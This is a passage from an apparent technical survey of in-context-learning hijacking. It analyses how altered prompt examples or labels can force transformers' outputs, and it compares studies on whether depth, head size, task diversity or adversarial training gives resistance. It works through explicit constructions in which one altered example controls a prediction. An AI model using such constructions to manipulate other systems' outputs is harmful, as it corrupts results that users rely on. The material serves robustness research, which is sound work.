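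Accuracy would be 50% only if something unrelated to the query's true class dominated the output. The memory's answer at x_⊥ is unrelated to the true class, but with c = 0.8 it is too small to outweigh the attacker's label. The trained models may have learned weights outside the gradient-descent family, or their many layers may amplify small deviations from that family when the prompt has far more weight in one direction than any training prompt did.

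With two classes, an attacker who pushed accuracy close to zero would control the model's answer, whereas at 50% the attacker has destroyed the model's ability to classify the query but cannot choose its output.

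## Whether deeper or larger models resist hijacking

When Li and colleagues hijacked classifiers with correct examples, deeper transformers kept more of their accuracy. Anwar and colleagues found no similar effect in regression. They trained GPT-2-style transformers of different depths, up to 16 layers, and attacked each by altering inputs or labels. The targeted attack error did not rise consistently with depth, although they cite earlier studies in which larger neural networks were naturally harder to attack.

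Architecture does not explain the disagreement, because Li and colleagues found that depth helped in both GPT-2-style and linear transformers. But the two groups used different attackers, tasks and measures of success.

### Why the two depth experiments disagree

Anwar and colleagues ran a new search against each model and put no limit on the size of the altered numbers, which makes a benefit of depth hard to see. Changing one input was usually enough to bring an 8-layer model close to the target. If a deeper model needed an altered input twice as large, the search could find one, and the two models would look equally vulnerable. Measuring the smallest change that reaches the target would reveal the difference. Label attacks often fell short of the target, so a benefit of depth would have been easier to see, but the search was weak for those attacks.

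Li and colleagues' attacker uses the same recipe for every model, and a different correct example might make a stronger attack. In the two-dimensional case used earlier, the memory is (0.8, 0), the step size is 0.05 and the query (0.5, 2) has the label +1. Suppose the prompt holds one example, (3, 6), correctly labeled +1. The memory predicts 2.4 for this example, which is too high, so one gradient step changes the weights to (0.59, −0.42). The output for the query then falls from 0.4 to −0.545, which gives the wrong class.

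Here, one correctly labeled example from the query's own class hijacks the prediction, which previously took three copies of the boundary example. Li and colleagues' rules exclude this example because its input vector is unusually long. If length is not limited, however, adding layers does not protect a linear transformer with fixed step sizes. A long enough input makes every step overshoot, and the attacker can choose the input's direction to give the error the desired sign.

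The distribution of tasks has an even larger effect. Li and colleagues' hidden vectors cluster around one direction, so a model that learns slowly from a misleading prompt can fall back on a good memory. Anwar and colleagues' hidden vectors are centred on zero, so a model that ignored the prompt would output zero. Setting the strength of the memory, c, to zero in the formula for a hijacked output leaves F − 1, where F is the share of the gap to the attacker's label that remains after all the steps. Unless the steps overshoot, F is below 1 and the output has the wrong sign. A single copy of the boundary example would then flip the prediction for every query at every depth. The benefit in Li and colleagues' theorem therefore depends on a memory that Anwar and colleagues' models lack.

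A classifier's answer changes only when its output crosses zero, so a deeper model that halves the attacker's influence can prevent the attacker from changing the answers to many queries. In regression, an attacker who can change a label by any amount can cancel the same improvement by doubling the change.

Targeted attack error can also make an unstable model look robust. When the feature attack built for one gradient step was applied to a two-step learner, the learner's answer was so far from the attacker's target that it would count as resistant by this measure. A rise in targeted attack error with depth would therefore not have proved that deeper models were safer.

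The two results are compatible. Depth can help a model with a good memory withstand a limited number of misleading examples, but there is no sign that it stops an attacker who can alter examples freely. A direct test would run both attacks on the same models and vary how tightly the training tasks cluster.

### What depth buys when the inputs vary

Both groups used the same input distribution in every task. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, let the input covariance vary between tasks. Its eigenvalues, which measure the spread of the inputs along different directions, can lie between α and β. The ratio κ = β/α measures how diverse the tasks are. A large κ slows gradient descent because no single step size suits every direction.

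Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a linear transformer that runs preconditioned gradient descent needs on the order of √κ layers to solve every such task. If the layers can also transform the inputs, the minimum falls to the order of log κ. Gradient descent with the unequal Chebyshev steps described earlier achieves the first limit, and Newton's method for inverting a matrix achieves the second. For κ = 100, ignoring constants, this means about 10 layers for gradient descent and 5 to 7 for Newton's method. Kumano's theorem on robust classification also requires more layers when the data are more complex.

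A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly. It can match the log κ limit, but known constructions for plain gradient descent need on the order of κ loops, or about 100 in this example. In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, with d = 10 and 20 examples per prompt, looped models were nearly as accurate as ordinary models with the same number of steps.

Ordinary deep models can be very fragile, because each layer can specialise in one kind of task. If the input covariance is s times the identity matrix, a gradient step of size a multiplies the remaining error by 1 − as. A three-layer model trained only on s = 1, 2 and 10 can use steps of 1, 1/2 and 1/10, so that for each of those values one layer removes the error completely. At s = 8, the three factors are −7, −3 and 0.2. Their product is 4.2, so the squared error is about 18 times that of a model that always predicts zero.

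A model that loops one layer three times cannot specialise like this. Its best step size for the same training tasks is about 0.16, which leaves about 17% of the squared error on average, more than the unlooped model leaves. On the unfamiliar task, s = 8, it leaves less than 0.1%, far less than the unlooped model.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the fragility can grow exponentially with depth. For any κ of at least 10, they construct a training distribution and a set of weights with the lowest possible training loss. If a share ε of the test prompts then have covariances between 8α and (1 − δ)β, the test loss is at least

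ε δ d · 9^(L−1).

In their set-up, always predicting zero gives a loss of d. With 8 layers and δ = 0.1, two such prompts in a million are enough to raise the average loss to d. The required shift is also tiny in Wasserstein distance (how far, on average, one distribution has to move to become another), since a shift of order L/(d · 9^(L−1)) is enough to cause a constant error.

This worst-case theorem shows that such a training distribution and such weights exist, not that ordinary training finds them. Gatmiry and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their experiments. They trained models on 2, 5 or 9 values of s between 1 and 8, then tested them on values up to 0.5 away. The looped models were more robust in every setting, and the difference was largest with only two training values.

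They also prove that if the training tasks include enough steep covariances in every direction, the best looped model works for any distribution of covariances in a slightly narrower range. Its loss is at most (1 − α/β)^(2L), a bound that shrinks with every loop.

Neither theorem directly addresses hijacking, because the shifted prompts still contain correct labels. But a feature attack also changes the covariance of the inputs in the prompt, and a single input with a very large norm can push it above β, where the guarantee for the looped model no longer holds. In the three-loop example, an input that raised the curvature in one direction to 30 would multiply the error in that direction by about 54. Looping does not stop label attacks either, because the predictions of a model that runs gradient descent are still linear in the labels.

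Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) tested looped transformers on inputs from normal, Laplace and uniform distributions with random covariances. The models closely followed normalised gradient descent and did better than ordinary gradient descent. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that looped models trained on binary addition varied widely between runs. Some extrapolated to much longer numbers, while others failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy on longer numbers was about 0.09 or 0.12, depending on how the number of loops was set, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary fixed-depth transformers.

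### Does a larger attention head help?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, measure a model's size by its head dimension, h. This is the length of the vectors that an attention head compares when it scores two columns. They study one-layer linear transformers on regression with noisy labels and ask how much damage an attacker can do by changing the distribution of the hidden vector w. The attacker can choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. For a prompt of M examples, they bound the worst-case risk, meaning the highest expected error the attacker can cause, by

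ordinary risk + C ρ √(d/h) + ρ²/(2√M) + terms of order 1/M.

The ρ√(d/h) term covers a shift in the average task, and the ρ² term covers a change in how widely the tasks spread. C does not depend on h. Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows as √h, so a head four times as large would tolerate twice the shift.

In this attack, the prompt contains correctly generated examples of an unfamiliar task, so a good learner can work out the new w from them. A hijacker makes the examples misrepresent the task, which the bound does not cover. A model could adapt perfectly to every new w and still give an answer determined by one false label.

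Zhang, Zhang and Liu also begin their proof with the doubtful claim that the trained model performs ridge regression exactly. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large estimates, and it requires inverting a matrix built from the examples in the prompt. They cite Ahn and colleagues, who instead proved that the best such model takes a single gradient step, preconditioned by a matrix W that does not adapt to the prompt. The two methods agree closely only when the prompt has many more examples than dimensions.

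This attacker can do much more damage to one gradient step than to ridge regression. With 40 examples, d = 20, label noise of variance 0.1 and a shift of ρ = 1, the attacker can lengthen every hidden vector by about 22%. A calculation from the standard error formulas shows that this shift raises the squared error of one gradient step from about 6.9 to 10.3, while the error of ridge regression stays at about 0.1. At this prompt length, the attack would hardly affect a model that performed ridge regression.

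Even if the ridge claim were true, it would not explain why larger heads help. The ridge formula does not contain h, so changing h cannot change its risk. The factor √(d/h) in the proof comes from what Zhang, Zhang and Liu call "linear multi-head scaling assumptions". They checked the derivation with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the algebra follows from the assumptions but not that a trained transformer satisfies them.

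The bound does not support unlimited √h growth either, because its ρ² term does not shrink as the head gets larger. If the tolerable increase in risk is 1 and the prompt has 20 examples, the bound cannot guarantee that the increase stays within this limit for a shift above about 3, whatever the head dimension.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu report that synthetic tests closely matched the prediction. They used head dimensions of 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, prompts of 10 or 20 examples, uneven input covariances and heavy-tailed noise. The correlation between the tolerable shift and √h was 0.991. On logarithmic scales the fitted slope was 0.453, slightly below the predicted 0.5. Over the whole range, the fitted slope gives a 12-fold increase in the tolerable shift, compared with the predicted 16-fold increase.

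However, most of these head dimensions are larger than the model can use. The synthetic tasks have 20 dimensions by default, so W is a 20 × 20 matrix, and a head dimension of 20 is enough to produce any such matrix. Increasing the head dimension from 64 to 1,024 therefore cannot improve the best possible one-layer model, and any gain in that range must come from imperfect training or from how the simulation represents capacity.

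*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same kind of one-layer model. A small head limits the rank of W, the number of independent directions it can use. Shi and colleagues prove that the best small model keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. If the labels depend only on those directions, a larger head adds noise without adding information. With 16 examples in the prompt and a variance of 1 for both the signal and the label noise, for instance, raising the rank from 10 to 20 adds about 1.25 to the squared error.

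If the labels also depend on the directions a small model ignores, the larger model gains information as well as noise, so the better size depends on the task. Shi and colleagues study random noise, not an attacker, but their solution implies that a false label of a given size has more influence in a larger model, which is the opposite of what *Bigger Is Safer* predicts. The false label's typical effect grows as the square root of the rank.

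### The test on 21 language models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu also tested 21 pretrained language models from five families, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. The models had to classify text as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled examples, and a sentiment task served as a control. The attacker flipped some labels in the prompt. The "safe radius" was the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. Flipping labels in the prompt is much closer to hijacking than the attack in the theorem is. Because the two attacks differ, Zhang, Zhang and Liu describe the test as qualitative.

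Their main evidence comes from four versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the safety task:

| Parameters | Head dimension | Layers | Safe radius, 4 examples | Safe radius, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 128 | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Doubling the head dimension should increase the safe radius by a factor of 1.41, but the radius rose by factors of only 1.08 and 1.16 from the smallest model to the next. It rose more between the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, although the head dimension stayed the same. Zhang, Zhang and Liu attribute this to the extra layers. That does not explain why, with eight examples, the largest model did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which has the same head dimension and number of layers.

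They also fit a power law to the four-example results for the three smaller models, reporting a slope of 0.276 and an R² of 0.999. The values in the table above give a slope of about 0.25 and an R² of only 0.77. Results from other families are no more consistent. The safe radius fell from 0.31 to 0.22 between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion versions of Pythia, and from 0.30 to 0.20 between the 590-million and 1.3-billion versions of Cerebras-GPT.

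The 70% threshold is also a problem because all the BLOOM and OPT models scored below it without any attack, so they had almost no safe radius to measure. Zhang, Zhang and Liu conclude that a model must be able to learn from examples before it can be robust. They report a correlation of 0.90 between unattacked accuracy and safe radius, but part of that correlation comes from the way safe radius is measured.

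A safe radius above 0.5 is also ambiguous, because a model that still answers correctly when most of the labels in its prompt are wrong seems to rely on the meanings of "safe" and "unsafe" that it learned in training. When the smallest Qwen model reached 0.60 on the sentiment task, Zhang, Zhang and Liu called this "pseudo-robustness" because the model was hardly using the examples. The same could be true of the 3-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.60 on the safety task.

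Shi and colleagues also flipped labels, using 16 examples per prompt and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew, while the smaller ones changed little. Larger models could still have larger safe radii. For example, a larger model could fall from 100% to 75% accuracy and stay above the threshold, while a smaller one falls from 72% to 69% and ends up below it.

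| Study | Attacker | What was scaled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | alters inputs or labels without limit, with a new search for each model | layers, up to 16 | no consistent gain in regression |
| Li and colleagues | repeats one correct example near the boundary | layers | deeper models more accurate under attack |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | none; the input covariance shifts | layers or loops | ordinary models can fail exponentially with depth; looped models are robust within the training range |
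| Zhang, Zhang and Liu, theory and synthetic test | shifts the distribution of tasks | head dimension | reported tolerance grows roughly as its square root |
| Zhang, Zhang and Liu, language models | flips labels | head dimension, layers and parameters | mixed, with several larger models less robust |
| Shi and colleagues, theory | none; random label noise | rank of W | larger models more sensitive when the extra directions carry no signal |
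| Shi and colleagues, language models | flips labels | parameters, up to 70 billion | larger models lose more accuracy |

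## How the variety of training tasks affects the vulnerability

In Li and colleagues' experiments, models resisted misleading examples partly because their training tasks were all similar, so each model could rely on what it had learned from them. Training data can also vary in the number of tasks, the range of inputs, and whether some examples in the prompts are corrupted. Each kind of variety affects hijacking differently, and training data can have a lot of one kind and none of another.

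### The number of training tasks

The theorem that altering one example is enough to control a one-layer linear transformer's output assumes unlimited training tasks, so training on more tasks cannot by itself prevent the attack. A model trained on few tasks is a more interesting case.

In most of the experiments described so far, every training prompt has a new hidden vector w. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew a fixed list of T vectors and reused them throughout training, with new inputs and label noise in every prompt. They trained 8-layer GPT-2-style transformers on tasks with d = 8, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, then tested them on tasks from the list and on new ones.

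The transformers were compared with two ideal predictors. The first has the list of training tasks and finds which of them best explains the examples. The second is ridge regression, the best method when w could be any vector drawn from a normal distribution. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the first predictor, doing very well on tasks from the list but badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, even though a model that had memorised the list would have done better on the training objective.

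Raventós and colleagues found the threshold for this change by training for longer on the same list of tasks. It lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training made the model more like the memorising predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. For a smaller 4-layer model, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold, while extra capacity raised it in the small model.

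Linear attention has a similar transition, but at a much smaller number of training tasks. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) solved this case exactly for very large d in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the transition at one task per dimension, even when the training tasks have a preferred direction, and regardless of the test tasks. This is a natural threshold, since with fewer tasks there are some directions in which no training task has any component. Raventós and colleagues' larger transformers had thresholds of roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ at d = 8, 16 and 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. Presumably a softmax transformer needs so many because it can memorise a long list of tasks.

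Later studies have looked at how memorising the training tasks competes with learning a general method during training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many. The model counts as memorising, roughly, when its test loss is more than six times its training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports both behaviours in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. At intermediate task diversity, a transformer first learned the general method, then switched to memorising with more training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which the general method is simpler but memorising eventually fits the training data better. The time before the switch grows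 faster than the number of tasks.

This leaves some doubt about whether a model above the threshold would start memorising if trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues trained small models for two million steps and saw no sign of it. Gibson and colleagues suspect that it never happens beyond a certain number of tasks. Their models, trained on Markov chains, memorised only some of the chains once there were more than about 256, and extrapolation suggested that they would memorise none beyond about 5,000.

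The number of tasks is also an incomplete measure of variety, since infinitely many tasks can all be similar, as Li and colleagues' were. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of diversity in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and again found a transition, from a solution that works only within the training distribution to one that works on every linear task.

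### What an ideal memorising model would allow

None of these groups attacked their models, but the memorising predictor's formula shows what an attacker could do to it. For known tasks w_1 to w_T and noise variance σ², it estimates the hidden vector as

ŵ = Σ p_t w_t, with p_t proportional to exp( −Σ (y_i − w_t·x_i)² / 2σ² ).

The weights p_t are positive and sum to one, and a task gets more weight the better it fits the examples. We derive the following consequences in this report. Because ŵ is a weighted average of known tasks, the answer to a query always lies between the smallest and largest answers that the known tasks would give. An attacker can change the weights but not the tasks, so even rewriting the whole prompt cannot push the answer outside that range.

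Suppose the model knows only the tasks (2, 1) and (−1, 1). For the query (1, 1) they give 3 and 0, so the answer stays between 0 and 3. Take the four-example prompt used earlier, which (2, 1) generated, and a noise variance of 0.25. If the attacker changes the first label from 2 to y, the weight on (2, 1) becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−12y − 30)).

| First label | Memorising model | One-layer linear transformer (W = I) |
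|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| −2.5 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| −3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| −47 | 0.00 | −10.00 |

The memorising model can never output −10, and an attacker cannot change its output for some queries, such as (0, 1), where both known tasks give 1. Within the range of outputs it can produce, however, its output is easier to shift than the other model's. A label of −3 looks fairly ordinary and is enough to make the model switch almost completely to the wrong task.

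With more known tasks, an attacker can still move the prediction to any value between the smallest and largest answers those tasks give for the query by altering one example. The attacker replaces the example's input with a copy of the query and then adjusts its label. Raising the label shifts weight towards tasks with larger answers, so the prediction rises steadily from the smallest answer towards the largest.

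The range of the known tasks' answers rules out extreme outputs, but it blocks fewer ordinary wrong answers as the number of known tasks, T, grows. Suppose the attacker wants the answer that a new random task would give. If that answer is ranked together with the T known answers, it is equally likely to take any rank, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(T + 1). The attacker therefore fails two times in three with two known tasks, but only 3% of the time with 64, which is about the most at which Raventós and colleagues' models still matched the memorising predictor.

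The limit that protects the model also makes it fail on new tasks. If the true w is (3, 3), the right answer to the query (1, 1) is 6, but no set of correct examples can make the model predict more than 3.

A linear transformer cannot be this kind of model, however few tasks it trains on, because its output is a polynomial in the labels. With a fixed list of tasks, w and −w are no longer equally likely, so the symmetry argument that removed the extra terms from its formula fails. Lu and colleagues therefore keep one of those terms:

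ŷ = (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i · W x_query) + (1/M) (m · x_query) Σ y_i²,

where m is another learned vector. The squared labels, which can limit a label attack, make no difference to a feature attack, since the added term doesn't contain the examples' inputs. One altered input can still produce any output unless W x_query happens to be zero. With very long prompts and only the tasks (2, 1) and (−1, 1), training can even end at W = I and m = 0, the weights it would reach with unlimited tasks. A first label of −47 then forces −10 as before. Lu and colleagues say that linear attention tends towards memorisation at low diversity, but this describes its accuracy on old and new tasks and implies no limit on its output.

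Trained softmax transformers probably fall between the memorising and general predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues predict their outputs closely as a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on the training. If that average also described the response to false examples, a 1% share of ridge regression would remove the limit on how far an attacker can move the output, though the attacker would need a label change about a hundred times larger than against ridge regression alone. But the comparisons all use prompts that a real task generated. Transformers often stop following a known algorithm once the numbers leave the training range, so the limit may also fail for that reason. An experiment could settle this with fairly little compute by attacking models trained on 64, 1,024 and 32,768 tasks and recording how far each output can move.

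### The range of input distributions

A model trained on one input distribution tends to fail on others. Gatmiry and colleagues' varied covariances were one case, and *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure in transformers trained on polynomials in one variable. Since a hijacker's altered inputs are often unusually large, training on a wider range of inputs would plausibly help.

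Training on more varied inputs would help with accuracy, but there is little reason to expect it to protect much against hijacking. Least squares and least trimmed squares both predict perfectly on noiseless prompts with enough examples, whatever the covariance of the inputs. Training on correct prompts therefore does not favor least trimmed squares, which ignores a false label, however varied the inputs are. At best, the model would have the limited resistance to feature attacks that least squares has.

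Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a seemingly stronger guarantee for transformers trained on a mixture of easy and hard nonlinear regression tasks. Such a model learns faster on easy tasks, and its error shrinks at the best possible rate for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence of the training distribution.

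Chi-squared divergence measures how much more often the test distribution produces some tasks than the training distribution did. With a divergence of 1, for instance, a group of tasks that made up one in 10,000 during training can make up at most about one in 100 at test time, and a task that training could never produce cannot appear at all. The guarantee therefore covers unlucky draws of genuine tasks, but not hijacked prompts, because once false examples are added, the examples no longer come from any single task.

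### Outliers in the training prompts

Of these sources of variety, only corrupted examples directly penalize a model for relying too heavily on its prompt. In *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) first tested 12-layer GPT-2-style models trained on noiseless regression with d = 20. They added six types of random noise to the labels in the test prompts and estimated how strong each type could be before accuracy dropped noticeably.

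The threshold was a standard deviation of 0.45 for normally distributed noise and 1.10 for uniform noise. It was much lower for multiplicative noise (0.23), which changes each label by a random percentage, and for salt-and-pepper noise (0.22), which changes only a few labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that transformers perform poorly under these last two types.

The multiplicative figure is misleading, however, because labels in this task have a standard deviation of about 4.5. A multiplier of 0.23 therefore produces typical errors of about 1.0, more than twice the threshold for normal noise. Of the six noise types, salt-and-pepper noise is the most similar to a hijack. By Cheng and colleagues' definition, a strength of 0.22 changes about 2.4% of the labels, or one label in a prompt of 40.

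They also trained models with normal noise in the labels. These did clearly better than models trained without noise when the test noise was above 0.5, and except in the smallest model they lost little accuracy on clean prompts. But this training prepares a model for small errors in all the labels, not for a huge error in one. The best response to normal noise is ridge regression, which is still linear in every label. On the four-example prompt, ridge regression tuned for a noise variance of 1 outputs −10 if the first label is −47, compared with −37 for least squares.

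In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park, Park and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two on much heavier corruption, using similar amounts of compute. In one task, each example had a 90% chance of being replaced by the same dummy example, whose input was a vector of ones. In the other, half of the examples were replaced by varying dummies whose inputs were orthogonal to w. The models had to predict only the labels of the genuine examples.

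Transformers and Mamba both learned to ignore dummies. Mamba did better than transformers when the dummy was always the same, especially when Park and colleagues then tested the models on clean prompts, but worse when the dummies varied. A hybrid called MambaFormer, which starts with a Mamba block and then alternates attention and Mamba blocks, learned both tasks efficiently.

These dummies are easier to recognise than an attacker's examples would be. The fixed dummy is always the same vector. The varied dummies have a whole vector as their label, whereas a genuine example has a single number followed by zeros. A model can therefore spot each dummy by itself, without estimating w and checking which examples fit. If an attacker changes a label from 2 to −3, the example still has the same format as a genuine one.

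The same limitation applies to the proof about Mamba in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* An outlier in this proof is an extra pattern added to an example's input. Examples with outliers have random labels in training, but at test time an attacker can label them by any rule. If a share p of the training examples contains outliers, and training and test prompts have the same length, a one-layer Mamba model still classifies accurately with any share below p in the test prompt. For a one-layer linear transformer trained on the same prompts, the guarantee holds only if the share of outliers in the test prompt is below one half.

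A threshold of one half is compatible with the theorem that a single example can control a linear transformer, because here the attacker cannot give any one example extra weight. Labels are +1 or −1, and the added pattern is orthogonal to everything in the query, so it does not affect the comparison between the example and the query. Each outlier therefore has the same weight as an ordinary example, and if the attacker flips the labels of more than half of the examples, the false labels outweigh the true ones.

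Mamba does better because its gate suppresses the outliers. In a simulation with 20 examples per prompt and outliers in 60% of the training examples, Mamba's error stayed below 1% even when nearly 80% of the test examples contained outliers, a higher share than the theorem covers. The linear transformer failed when more than 50% of the test examples contained outliers.

The guarantee covers only new outliers that are linear combinations of the training outliers, with coefficients that have a positive sum, possibly plus an unrelated component. It does not cover the exact opposite of the training outliers. It also does not cover false labels without an added pattern, because the gate would have nothing to detect. The gate also favours examples near the query, which an attacker could exploit by placing altered examples there. In a test on film reviews, the added pattern was the phrase "James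 Bond", which appeared in three quarters of the examples. Mamba's accuracy was 74.1% with those examples farthest from the query and 72.0% with them closest. The linear transformer scored about 70% either way.

*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) reports a comparable benefit on real data. TACTIC detects anomalies in tables by comparing each row with others in its context. When some of those context rows were unlabelled anomalies, most competing methods got noticeably worse. A version of TACTIC trained on contaminated contexts also lost some accuracy, but its lead grew. The anomalies were naturally occurring rows, not ones chosen to mislead the model.

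The results are encouraging for corruption similar to that used in training. An attacker will look for a different kind, so Anwar and colleagues generate corrupted training examples by attacking the model itself.

### Clean examples and an attacked query

Two studies examine whether variety in the training tasks can make a model robust to an attacker who changes the query but not the examples. This attack resembles the usual adversarial example, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. It differs from hijacking, which corrupts the information from which the model learns the task, because the model can still learn the task correctly.

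Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, train a one-layer linear transformer on d classification tasks. In each task, one coordinate of the input equals the label, and the others are only weakly correlated with the label. The strong coordinate represents something like the shape of an object in a photograph, and the weak ones represent faint textures. The attacker can change every coordinate of the query by a small amount, which hardly affects the strong coordinate but can reverse all the weak ones.

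The best weights can be worked out exactly. Standard training produces a model that uses every coordinate, so small changes to many weak coordinates add up to a wrong answer. Adversarial training, which uses queries that an attacker has altered, produces a model that relies mostly on the strong coordinates. If strong features are 20 times the size of weak ones, the standard model becomes vulnerable when weak features outnumber strong ones by about 20 to 1, and the adversarially trained model becomes vulnerable at about 400 to 1. Against a strong enough attacker, the best weights are all zero and the model gives no answer.

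The adversarially trained model keeps its robustness on new tasks, even when the prompt contains only clean examples. On pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the standard model classified 94% of clean queries and 4% of attacked ones correctly, compared with 93% and 72% for the adversarially trained model. The gain was smaller on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 21% to 34% and lowered clean accuracy from 68% to 64%.

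The weights that Kumano and colleagues derive also allow a check, made here, on what a hijacker could do to each model. Let s_i be the sum of the coordinates of x_i. The outputs are

standard: (1/n) Σ (s_i + y_i)² × (sum of the query's coordinates),

adversarial: (1/n) Σ (s_i + y_i)(x_i · x_query).

In the standard model, the examples affect the answer only through a sum of squares, which cannot be negative, so the predicted class is the sign of the sum of the query's coordinates. No altered example can reverse this prediction, but the model also learns nothing about the task from its prompt. It can still classify well because every useful feature in the set-up agrees with the label on average, after preprocessing flips any that don't.

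The adversarially trained model does learn from its examples, so a single altered example can control its prediction. For the query (1, 0.1), an altered example with the input (−t, t) and the label +1 contributes −0.9t to the sum. A large enough t makes the prediction negative whatever the other examples contain. In this set-up, the model can be hijacked only if it was trained against altered queries. This is an oddity of a very simple model, but it shows that robustness to altered queries may be a poor guide to robustness to altered examples.

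### Optimal robustness and the number of layers

Kumano later extended the analysis to deeper linear transformers and a broader family of tasks. Each input is x = y U a, where a comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a random rotation. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own U, which the model has to infer from the examples. The attacker can move the query up to a distance ρ in any direction. The theorems assume that ρ is smaller than the length of μ, because otherwise the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes.

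For a known rotation, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack is linear. Its weights, before rotation, are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ, where τ solves τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ‖ = ρ.

Without an attacker, τ is zero and the classifier divides each coordinate's mean by its variance, so noisy coordinates get less weight. As ρ grows, τ grows and the variances matter less. This spreads the weight more evenly, so the attacker has no single heavily weighted coordinate to target.

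When Σ = diag(1, 4), μ = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.54, the best direction without an attack is (1, 0.25). Under attack, τ is 1 and the weights are (1/2, 1/5), so the best direction becomes (1, 0.4). The length of the weights is √0.29, or about 0.54, as the equation requires.

A transformer needs enough layers to produce this direction. In Kumano's construction, one layer can produce only μ, and each further layer adds another multiplication by Σ, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. The number of these vectors needed, r, equals the number of different variances in Σ among the directions where μ has a nonzero component. In the example, r is 2 and the two vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 4). Taking 1.2 times the first minus 0.2 times the second gives (1, 0.4).

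The normal distribution gives the error rate for each direction:

| Weights | Obtained from | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | one layer | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| (1, 0.25) | two layers, standard training | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| (1, 0.4) | two layers, adversarial training | 13.7% | 26.1% |

Kumano proves the general version of this pattern. If L is at least r, some set of weights brings the error under attack to within order 1/n of the optimum for every rotation, where n is the number of examples in both training and test prompts. Adversarial training on T tasks finds weights whose error is within order 1/√T + 1/n of the optimum, if it reaches the lowest possible training loss. Increasing only the number of examples or only the number of tasks is therefore not enough to reach the optimum.

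Training on more varied tasks helps the model find the rotation, but standard training leaves a fixed gap whenever r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The gap remains because standard training selects the best classifier for clean queries, which differs from the best classifier for attacked queries unless r is 1.

In the two-dimensional example, though, the gap is only 0.6 percentage points, less than the benefit of the second layer. It was much larger in Kumano's simulation with d = 100 and r = 10, where a ten-layer model stayed far from the optimum with standard training but essentially reached it with adversarial training. Two layers were already nearly enough, so the condition L ≥ r is sufficient but may require more depth than a model needs in practice.

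Robustness lowers accuracy on clean queries, even with unlimited data. In the example, the error on clean queries rises from 13.2% to 13.7%. Kumano also tested six-layer softmax transformers on images from classes not seen in training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack more, from 23.8% to 62.4%, and lowered clean accuracy by only 3.4 points. Robust prediction can also need more examples. In one case that Kumano gives, standard prediction gets within a set distance of its optimum with one example, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples.

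The conditions are fairly strict. Every task must have the same μ and Σ, so a "new" task differs from the old ones only by a rotation. The main theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum. Kumano's proof that gradient flow reaches it covers only two layers and r of at most 2, with a single trained matrix.

The guarantee also does not cover false examples. Kumano's construction is still a linear transformer, so one altered example can change its output by an arbitrarily large amount. A model could therefore classify attacked queries as well as any classifier can and still be entirely vulnerable to hijacking.

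## Training on attacked prompts

In adversarial training, the trainer attacks prompts while the model is still learning and trains it to answer them correctly. The attacks can target the examples in a prompt as well as the query.

### The minimax problem

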